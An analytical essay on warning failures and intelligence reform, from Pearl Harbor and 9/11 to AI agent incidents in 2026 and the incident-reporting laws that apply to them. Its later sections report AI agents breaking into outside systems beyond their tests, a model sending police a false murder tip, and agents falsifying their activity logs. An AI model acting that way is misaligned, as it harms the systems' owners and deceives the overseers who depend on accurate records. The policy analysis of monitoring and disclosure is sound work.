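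Shin Bet and military intelligence also consulted each other by telephone before deciding, and they reached a consensus. In practice, this is close to a rule that everyone must agree. If each agency had written down a probability at midnight without speaking to the other, the two figures might have differed. Nobody can know whether separate judgements would have changed the outcome, because both agencies had believed the same thing for years.

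A devil's advocate's job is to dispute the prevailing view, so he will write a dissenting note whether or not an attack is coming. The note's existence is therefore no evidence of danger, and readers can learn something only from his reasons. This limits the value of the independence he seems to provide at little expense. Stein concludes that devil's advocates "have failed again and again". In 2023 the devil's advocate had specific reasons, and his readers may have ignored them partly because they expected him to disagree.

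### How redundancy can make each body less careful

In the calculation, each office works equally hard no matter how many others there are. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, asked what happens when effort does depend on the number of others. After September 11, experts were urging Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities, and Sagan argued that this might make the facilities less secure.

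Sagan gave three reasons. The first was common-cause failure, since an extra guard might be working with the thieves and could disable the whole system. The second was social shirking, in which each guard pays less attention because others are also on watch. The third was overcompensation, in which people feel safer and take bigger risks.

In Hawaii, Kimmel and Short each relied on the other, which is an example of social shirking. Two Israeli cases are examples of overcompensation. In 1973 the army trusted Zeira's promise of advance warning and did not plan properly for a surprise attack. Before 2023 Israel spent over a billion dollars on a barrier around Gaza with sensors, cameras and remotely controlled guns. Commanders trusted the barrier to warn of an attack and hold it off, so they collected less intelligence on Hamas's field commanders and stationed fewer troops there. When Hamas attacked,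 it disabled the cameras' transmitters with cheap drones.

Sagan's argument shows what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In *How a System Backfires*, Navid Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security force as its managers added guards. His results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is strong enough, under certain assumptions, to reverse the benefit of adding guards, but someone still has to check those assumptions against real guards. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan had proved only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan himself acknowledged.

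The example of the three offices supports Bunn. Suppose each office relies on the others and lets its own miss rate rise from 40 per cent to 60. If any one of them may sound the alarm, together they miss 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of dangers. Each would have to miss about 74 per cent before the three did worse than one careful office that misses 40 per cent. Carelessness does much more harm under the stricter rules. If the three offices needed a majority to sound the alarm and each missed 60 per cent, together they would miss 64.8 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the single careful office.

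### Posner's objection and the consolidators' reply

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, argued against the 2004 American intelligence reforms in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005). He thought the 9/11 Commission had concluded too much from one failure that looked preventable only in hindsight. In his view, agencies had not combined the clues mainly because there was too much information, because secrecy has legitimate purposes and because agencies hoard what they know. He argued that a new intelligence chief would not remove those causes, and that centralizing intelligence would reduce competition between analysts, narrow the range of threats taken seriously and leave the President with fewer interpretations of ambiguous evidence.

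Israel's experience in 1973 is good evidence for Posner's argument. Meir and Dayan asked the right questions, but the only people who could answer them had written the estimate that the two leaders doubted. The argument is weaker for 2023, when Israel had several agencies but very little competition between their ideas.

Supporters of consolidation can fairly reply that the American agencies were not redundant in 2001. Each of Landau's spare parts can do the whole job, but the CIA knew about Mihdhar's visa and the FBI knew about the flight schools, so neither agency could substitute for the other. Agencies like these have to pool their evidence before anyone can usefully compare their judgements.

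They can also point out that good analysts are scarce. Suppose a country's good analysts miss 40 per cent of dangers when they work in one office, and splitting them among three offices raises each office's miss rate to 60 per cent. The figures are then the same as for the offices that had grown careless, and relying on a majority of the three would be worse than relying on the single office.

Someone also has to hear from the offices, compare their reasons and decide what to do. The former deputy foreign minister who criticized the devil's advocate unit thinks that more agencies without an overseer would only add to the confusion. He wants an independent body that can see raw intelligence from every agency and reports to ministers and parliament. Consolidation of the kind in the American act of 2004 does not have to produce a single opinion. He notes that the act requires the Director of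 National Intelligence to set up a process for "red team" analysis, in which analysts deliberately attack a prevailing view.

Posner and the consolidators mostly worry about different steps of warning. Posner's argument is strongest on judging evidence, because a second opinion can catch a mistake, while theirs is strongest on pooling it, because evidence divided among agencies leaves none of them with enough to judge. A country could therefore give the same evidence to several offices, each under a different superior, and have them judge it separately before they confer. Israel has nothing like the Director of National Intelligence or Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to arrange this. Roll reports that Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, two former military intelligence officers, have suggested an integrator who would coordinate the agencies but not write the national assessment.

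## Why reforms prepare for the previous failure

Israel's reformers after 1973 and America's after September 11 drew opposite lessons because each group was correcting its own country's latest mistake. Critics of reform say this happens almost every time. In their account, a disaster briefly lets politicians pass changes that were impossible before, and investigators spend that period explaining the one disaster. The government then adopts remedies suited to the details of that disaster, which may do nothing, or do harm, when the next danger takes a different form.

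If the critics are right, reforms should work well against a repeat of the old failure and badly against anything else. The CIA's early record in Korea fits this prediction, because pooling the departments' evidence could not correct an assumption they all shared.

### The short period after a disaster

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often mobilized afterwards, some to widen the debate and others to contain it.

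Not every disaster leads to a law. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. The damage was highly visible, and Birkland credits the public's anger with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill cleanups. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results because it did less visible harm and politicians were already sharply divided over nuclear power.

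Because the period is short, the proposals that pass are often ones written years earlier. *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004* (Zelikow, 2012) traces the idea of a Director of National Intelligence to a 1971 report by James Schlesinger, then a White House budget official. Schlesinger worried about the rapid growth of the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon's hold over them. Congress created the post 33 years later. The 2004 reform therefore responded to an old quarrel between the CIA and the Pentagon as well as to the details of September 11, which is a reason to doubt the simplest version of the critics' claim.

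Governments sometimes adopt a reform before anyone has explained the failure. Birkland points out in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* that the government created the Department of Homeland Security two days before it established the 9/11 Commission. He calls some official reports "fantasy documents" because officials produce them mainly to show that they have done something.

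### How much changed before September 11

Reformers of American intelligence mostly failed when they had no disaster to point to. Zegart collected twelve unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and September 2001. The studies contained 514 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies. By September 11 the government had fully carried out 35 of the 340, or 10 per cent, partly carried out another 30, and carried out seven to an unknown extent. It had done nothing about the other 268, or 79 per cent.

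To compile the list, Zegart started with fourteen studies that congressional investigators had named. She dropped seven that were classified, too late or about agencies outside her subject, and found five more through interviews and a reference book on government advisory bodies. She then asked people who had worked on the studies, and officials in the agencies concerned, what had happened to each recommendation. She used at least two sources for each one, and if they disagreed she accepted the more generous answer. She left out 20 recommendations that proposed no practical step or dealt narrowly with saving money, and 25 whose outcome she could not settle with three sources.

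The count has limits, some of which Zegart acknowledges. Governments may appoint a commission to deflect blame, and some commissions propose ideals that nobody expects to be adopted. A few of the recommendations that agencies carried out only called for further study. The count also weights minor and major suggestions equally, and 128 of the 340 came from two documents, a House committee's staff study and the FBI's own strategic plan. Zegart did not make a similar count for the years after 2001, so we cannot calculate how much difference the attacks made. Still, her generous scoring makes it unlikely that she overlooked many successful reforms.

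### What investigators notice afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how an event ended to think the ending was easier to predict than it was. The standard experiment is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. In his essay *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced his thinking, particularly about how hindsight led people to blame Admiral Kimmel.

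Fischhoff gave students a short description of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He did not tell one group how the war ended. He told each of four other groups that a different outcome had happened: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description. On average, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent.

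Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events, and in every one the students who had heard an outcome thought it more likely. On average, hearing an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it. In a second experiment he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the effect was almost as large.

Later evidence is mixed. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failures. The larger failure, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference in its main test. So the bias is probably real, but often weaker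 than Fischhoff found.

Even his original result would not make a surprise attack look inevitable. Suppose a well-informed officer in November 1941 would have put the chance of an air raid on Pearl Harbor at 5 per cent. Doubling the odds, from 1:19 to 2:19, would raise that to about 10 per cent. Hindsight may do more damage by changing which facts seem important. In the description of the Gurkha war, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of importance, one set of students rated this fact 5.8 if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. An investigator who knows that hijackers trained at flight schools will likewise think the reports about flight schools were the ones that mattered, and may recommend a system that is good at finding such reports.

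Warning investigators about hindsight bias is unlikely to help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the field, reports that such warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct what they could have known at the time might reduce the bias.

Investigators' instructions further limit what they can examine. The 9/11 Commission had to explain one set of attacks. The commission that President Bush appointed to study the mistaken intelligence on Iraq had no authority to examine how policymakers had used it. The Hart-Rudman Commission reviewed all of American national security without a recent disaster to explain. In January 2001 it warned that weak institutions left the country exceptionally vulnerable to a catastrophic terrorist attack, but the government made no major change before September. Reformers thus have to choose between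 a broad inquiry that struggles to get attention and one that has the public's attention but usually a narrow subject.

### Waiting for attention to fade

An agency that dislikes a reform can often weaken it once the public has lost interest. Within months of the 2004 Act, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld barred the Director of National Intelligence from transferring staff out of the Pentagon's intelligence agencies without the Pentagon's agreement. In June 2005 Bush appointed John Russack, a career intelligence official, to develop a system for sharing information among all the agencies. Zegart reports that Russack began with a staff of two and left after seven months. In December 2005 former members of the 9/11 Commission gave the government a D for information sharing. In July 2006 a task force of the Markle Foundation, a private research body, found that officials were becoming less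 committed to the work.

Zegart finished her book in 2007, too soon to judge the reforms' long-term effects. But the Silberman-Robb Commission on Iraq had already found the same resistance in 2005. Intelligence officials admitted to the commission that their agencies had "an almost perfect record of resisting external recommendations".

### The Federal Emergency Management Agency before Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helps states and cities prepare for disasters and recover from them. After September 11, Congress put it into the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that nothing about the emergency response to the attacks justified the move. New York's officials responded reasonably well, even though they lost their emergency operations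 center at the World Trade Center and had to relocate it twice.

The worst failures had been in intelligence and border control. But the CIA, the FBI and important parts of the Defense Department stayed outside the new department, even though some of them had missed the coming disaster. Congress did reorganize FEMA, which had not caused the disaster but was politically weaker and less able to resist.

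The Department of Homeland Security moved preparedness work from FEMA to a separate office. Federal grants helped local governments buy equipment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Officials wrote a new national response plan, which was only months old when Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005. The storm flooded New Orleans and killed more than a thousand people, and federal help was slow to arrive. Michael Chertoff, the department's secretary, eventually indicated that most of the problems with the response were within FEMA.

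Terrorism was not the only reason for FEMA's decline. Before September 11, the Bush administration had canceled Project Impact, a program that helped communities reduce the damage from future disasters. When Katrina came, Mayor Ray Nagin of New Orleans and his staff also failed to carry out the city's own emergency plan. The White House argued that the storm would have overwhelmed even the stronger FEMA of the 1990s, while other researchers think the old agency would have held up longer. Birkland accepts that the White House may be right, but his claim that FEMA was losing its ability to deal with natural disasters does not depend on whether the earlier agency would have coped better with Katrina.

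Officials then began to fix the newest failure. In 2006 Congress returned the preparedness work to FEMA. The administration also replaced its response plan, but it tried to write the new one with almost no help from the state and local emergency managers who had used the old one.

### Two opposite lessons

The lesson the intelligence agencies drew from September 11 was nearly the opposite of the one they needed next. In October 2002 they estimated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found neither chemical or biological stockpiles nor a revived nuclear program. The Silberman-Robb Commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

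In 2001 officials failed to connect related pieces of evidence, and in 2002 they connected unrelated ones. Most of the agencies treated Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes as a sign of nuclear work, although specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were probably for rockets. An analyst who learned only from September 11 would need less evidence before telling officials that scattered reports formed a pattern, while one who learned only from Iraq would need more. Betts had described the same difficulty in 1978, when he compared the Cyprus crisis with the 1973 Middle East war.

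The two lessons conflict less if we separate pooling evidence from judging it. The Silberman-Robb Commission wanted the agencies to do both better. It criticized their assumptions about Iraq and complained that dozens of projects to improve information sharing had produced only "minor advances".

Congress had some chance to learn from both failures when it wrote the 2004 Act. Zelikow says both September 11 and concern about the quality and independence of analysis influenced the law. This may be why the act, which was mostly about coordination, also required a process for challenging prevailing views. Two different disasters close together may produce a better-balanced reform than either would alone.

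Neither disaster led to much improvement in long-range analysis. The Silberman-Robb Commission found that demands for daily intelligence were crowding it out, and that in some cases the agencies knew less about dangerous countries' nuclear programs than they had five or ten years earlier. Michael Hayden told senators in 2006, shortly before he became CIA director, that the pressure of current events might be worse than it had ever been.

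### When preparing for the last disaster works

A narrow reform can be worth making if the same failure could happen again. In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. After an investigation, NASA inspected the shuttles' heat shields much more closely and took steps to protect their wings from foam. It still had other shuttles of the same design to fly, so it needed a remedy that suited the details of the accident.

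People also repeat their mistakes. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of emergency responders, cites anecdotal evidence that the same errors recur across incidents. A reporting system built around the AI incidents of 2026 could be valuable if companies keep running similar systems. Narrow reforms are less dependable against terrorists and armies, who can see which defenses their enemy has strengthened and attack another way.

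FEMA is a good test of whether reforms that improve an agency's general abilities also help it handle a different danger. The agency had long concentrated on civil defense, and it responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992. The next year President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, a former Arkansas state emergency manager, to run it. Witt shifted the agency's focus to natural disasters and had it work more closely with states and cities. According to Birkland, this approach succeeded during the Midwest floods that summer. But Witt had been in charge for only a few months, and river floods usually develop more slowly than hurricanes, which gives officials more time to respond.

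September 11 was a harder test, because FEMA had spent eight years preparing mainly for storms, floods and earthquakes. Birkland judges that it coordinated charities and managed volunteers well after the attacks. Local officials deserve most of the credit for the response, and Witt had left FEMA by then. Still, FEMA was useful after a terrorist attack when Witt had rebuilt it for natural disasters, and it did badly in a hurricane after Congress reorganized it around terrorism. The most likely reason is that federal officials need to work well with local governments and volunteers in any disaster, but rarely need equipment for detecting nerve gas.

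## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who knew and who had to be told

Between May and August 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached computer systems outside the two companies, which nobody had intended. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models.

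None of the incidents did much harm, but they tested how quickly news of a dangerous failure reaches the people who need it. Government departments held the evidence in 1941 and 2001, but in 2026 most of it was in the logs of the company whose agent had misbehaved. Other people usually learned of an incident only after that company had checked its logs, understood what it had found and decided to tell them.

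### Who knew, and when

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected body knew | When a government was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 20 | During the attack, but not who was responsible | By July 16, by Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 11 | Email sent September 10, read September 11 |
| State Department visa site | May and August | Late September | October 8 | October 8 |

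Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion on its own. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main attack to July 8 and its peak to July 11–13. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was.

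The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Although the companies were in touch, neither connected Hugging Face's evidence of the attack with OpenAI's logs, which showed who was behind it. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover the next day that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on July 21. It later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

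OpenAI found the Australian breach in old records, during a wide review of its models' behavior that it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. On June 19, an agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had written up the incident by August 12, but the company told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

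Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces the warning using almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. At 2:42 a.m. on September 10, OpenAI wrote to a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for public reports of security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email until a routine check the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact, and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, that evening. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on September 19. That day a member of the responsible minister's staff suggested briefing the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

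Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government and had done so in an unacceptable way. He had good reason to complain, but his own officials then took nine days to tell his office. Alarmingly, an AI agent had found and used a flaw in an old statistics website without anyone telling it to. But an email about such a flaw looks like routine maintenance, and the staff who opened it were responsible for securing websites, not for assessing AI.

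An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one application to May 2026 and the other 19 to August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025. If the 2026 date is right, the model submitted those 19 after Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts in July 2026, starting with cybersecurity tests.

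The White House said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The company told the State Department on Thursday, October 8, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports, and published an account the next day. In the same review, Anthropic found on September 28 that another of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder on July 18. It told the police on October 7.

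In each case where the dates are clear, the developer took longer to notice the incident than to report it. OpenAI needed 12 days from the start of the main attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents, and one more day to say so. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days and then unreported for another 29. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days and unreported for nine more. Collecting the evidence, the first of the five steps of warning, was therefore the slowest.

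### What the law required

Incident reporting is a rule or practice under which a developer tells a public body that its AI system caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. California's rule is in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A large developer that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

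Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, if this leads to death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring.

A California State Assembly committee analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

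The office keeps the reports confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests, though officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Counsel Stack). From 2027 the office will publish a report on the incidents it hears about, according to CalMatters (2025). The office, Cal OES, says large developers must also send it regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are closer to strategic warning than incident reports are, because a developer can write one before anything has gone wrong, though each developer is judging its own risk.

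At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The breach didn't kill or injure anyone, so it was easy to rule out the first three kinds of incident.

Deception is harder to rule out. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out the deception. OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking skill, so it falls outside the exclusion, although KQED says otherwise. However, a developer must report deception only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, so Snow's conclusion is defensible.

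State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said while running for Congress that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, worried that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An office that receives no reports cannot tell whether companies had nothing to report or were breaking the law by not reporting.

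The European Union's rules are broader. Under Article 55 of its AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives companies two days to make a first report of serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

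The Hugging Face breach fits the code's cybersecurity category much better than any of California's. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organization. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

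Two more American states have passed laws that were not yet fully in force in the summer of 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Tam also notes that several bills in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory nationwide, but that none has become law.

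### GovAI and Carnegie on better rules

GovAI mainly complains that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from companies' own announcements, the breached organizations, independent researchers and government testers, while laws that already required incident reports produced little. It wants reporting rules to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. All three cases happened during the companies' own tests, so such rules would be much more likely to cover them.

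GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face attack and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' actions. But Mission Local reports that the investigators could look only at the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. (Forlini gives a shorter period, starting on July 7.) The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the attack.

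OpenAI chose what METR and Redwood could ask about, so they could establish what the agents did but not what OpenAI's staff knew. That falls short of the accountability a warning owner needs. Unlike the departments of 1941, OpenAI probably has records of who knew what. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, whose terms OpenAI cannot set.

GovAI's other proposals would help detect incidents like these sooner. They would specify which data developers have to preserve and make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. If Hugging Face had been able to do that, it could have called OpenAI during the attack. Developers would also have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that the repairs were made.

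Applying California's 15-day reporting deadline to all three cases would have changed little by itself. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, so the deadline would not have sped that up. OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did, but to California rather than to Australia. Anthropic told the State Department within about two weeks of finding the visa applications, so the deadline would have made little or no difference there. Wider rules would mainly help with companies less willing to come forward, and would let one office compare reports from different developers.

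That office would also receive a lot of noise. OpenAI's retrospective review covered billions of runs, and if even a tiny share of them were near misses, the reports could overwhelm a small staff. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a Carnegie Endowment report, led by Scott Singer, on implementing SB 53. It lists how to sort incident information among the first choices California has to make, along with which companies the law should cover and how detailed their published safety plans should be.

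Carnegie's report defends the general design of SB 53. AI changes so quickly that laws written too early may lock in the wrong remedies, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and government bodies check their claims. But the report also says California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident to the state, so the law gave the state nothing to check.

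Carnegie and GovAI both say governments need better incident reports, but they are not fully independent of each other, because two of the Carnegie report's writers work at GovAI. One of the report's writers has since joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but they show how few people know the subject well, which will make it hard to find investigators with no ties to the AI companies.

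### What voluntary disclosure can show

The companies present their announcements as a service to others. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders and show what AI models could now do. It also promised to keep notifying the owners of other services its models had used. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that it had found by searching its own records. It encouraged other developers to do the same in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). According to a later Anthropic post, the company then gave METR an initial eight weeks to investigate, which could be extended if both sides agreed. METR said OpenAI's cooperation set "an excellent precedent".

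Critics object that the companies still decide what to reveal. According to Fortune (2026), AI executives demanded more detail from OpenAI in July, while its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI published a 37-page report in August, but Forlini notes that it left out the instructions researchers had given the agents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, said it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when.

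Anthropic's October report drew similar complaints. It did not say how many incidents the company had found, and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety organization Nightingale Collective, called the disclosures insufficient, according to Washington Post reporting cited in 24h's *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*. Anthropic said it had left out the names of outside organizations partly because some had asked it to, which is a fair reason to withhold names but does not explain why it left out the number of incidents.

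OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that no American law clearly required them to disclose. But outsiders can't tell from such announcements how common the incidents are. In July, KQED asked how often models had misbehaved at companies that decided not to mention it. Google and Meta have since reported similar cases. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that barely looks, and if the public treats the thorough company as the more dangerous one, other companies will learn to search less.

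Candid reporting can also expose a company to legal risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a good report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. GovAI proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. These would have to be narrow. Australia set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether the Medicare breach was a crime, and a company should not be able to avoid that question just by emailing a report.

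Developers can already share warnings privately. Several, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to tell one another about security flaws, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, could not establish how they use it. Such an agreement does not oblige them to warn a victim or a government. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that notifying those affected was "not optional", though it named no penalty.

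### Easterly's comparison with 2001

Jen Easterly worked in counterterrorism and led the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American civilian networks, from 2021 to 2025. In August she argued in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026) that the summer's incidents resembled the scattered signs of 2001 and were easy to dismiss because they had done no serious harm. She called for a weekly council at which frontier developers and senior intelligence and security officials would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council would send a classified assessment to one White House official, who would be accountable for deciding what to do. She thought this needed no new agency or law.

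The comparison with 9/11 is weaker than it first looks. In 2001 the signs pointed to people planning a particular attack, and agencies might have found two of the hijackers if they had pooled those signs. The agents of 2026 were trying to complete tests, so combining the three cases would not reveal a plot. The cases do show that developers could lose track of their own systems for weeks. That is strategic warning, which calls for better controls and monitoring rather than a search for an imminent attack.

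Easterly's other examples are the *Challenger* explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear accident. All of them ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often no disaster followed similar warnings. But she accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, and a weekly meeting is a precaution that takes little effort.

Her council would have a duty to judge the evidence and could speak directly to someone able to act on it. Its weakness is that, without a new law, it would learn only what companies chose to tell it. OpenAI could not have told the council about the Medicare breach in June or July, because it had not yet found the breach. But it could have mentioned it at any of about four weekly meetings between August 12 and September 10. The council might also have helped in the week of July 16, when officials could have asked every developer in the room whether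 the agent that attacked Hugging Face was theirs.

Easterly wants the council to identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signs each week. This is worst-case analysis, one of the remedies Betts doubted in 1978, and it could produce a frightening assessment every time. She also asks for the evidence against each scenario, which would help, but officials reading the assessments would still need to know how likely the council thinks each scenario is.

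## The Super Intelligence Force and federal warning of AI danger

On October 4, 2026, about two months after Jen Easterly proposed a weekly council on AI incidents, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It could do some of the same work as Easterly's proposed council. One of its jobs is to design a system for AI developers to tell the federal government when something goes wrong. In mid-November its members were still working on that system, and no federal law required developers to report anything.

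Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force deals with the AI that companies are building now. In September, Trump ordered departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents other than laws, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than any person.

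### Members, charter and deadline

Clayton has three colleagues on the force. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump asked it to coordinate federal work so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests.

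Gold (2026) first reported, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the Force adopted its charter on October 15. This started a 120-day period, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The members must give the President recommendations on how to oversee the technology by the end of that period, on February 12, 2027. At the same meeting, they commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". According to the White House, nobody discussed new laws or rules.

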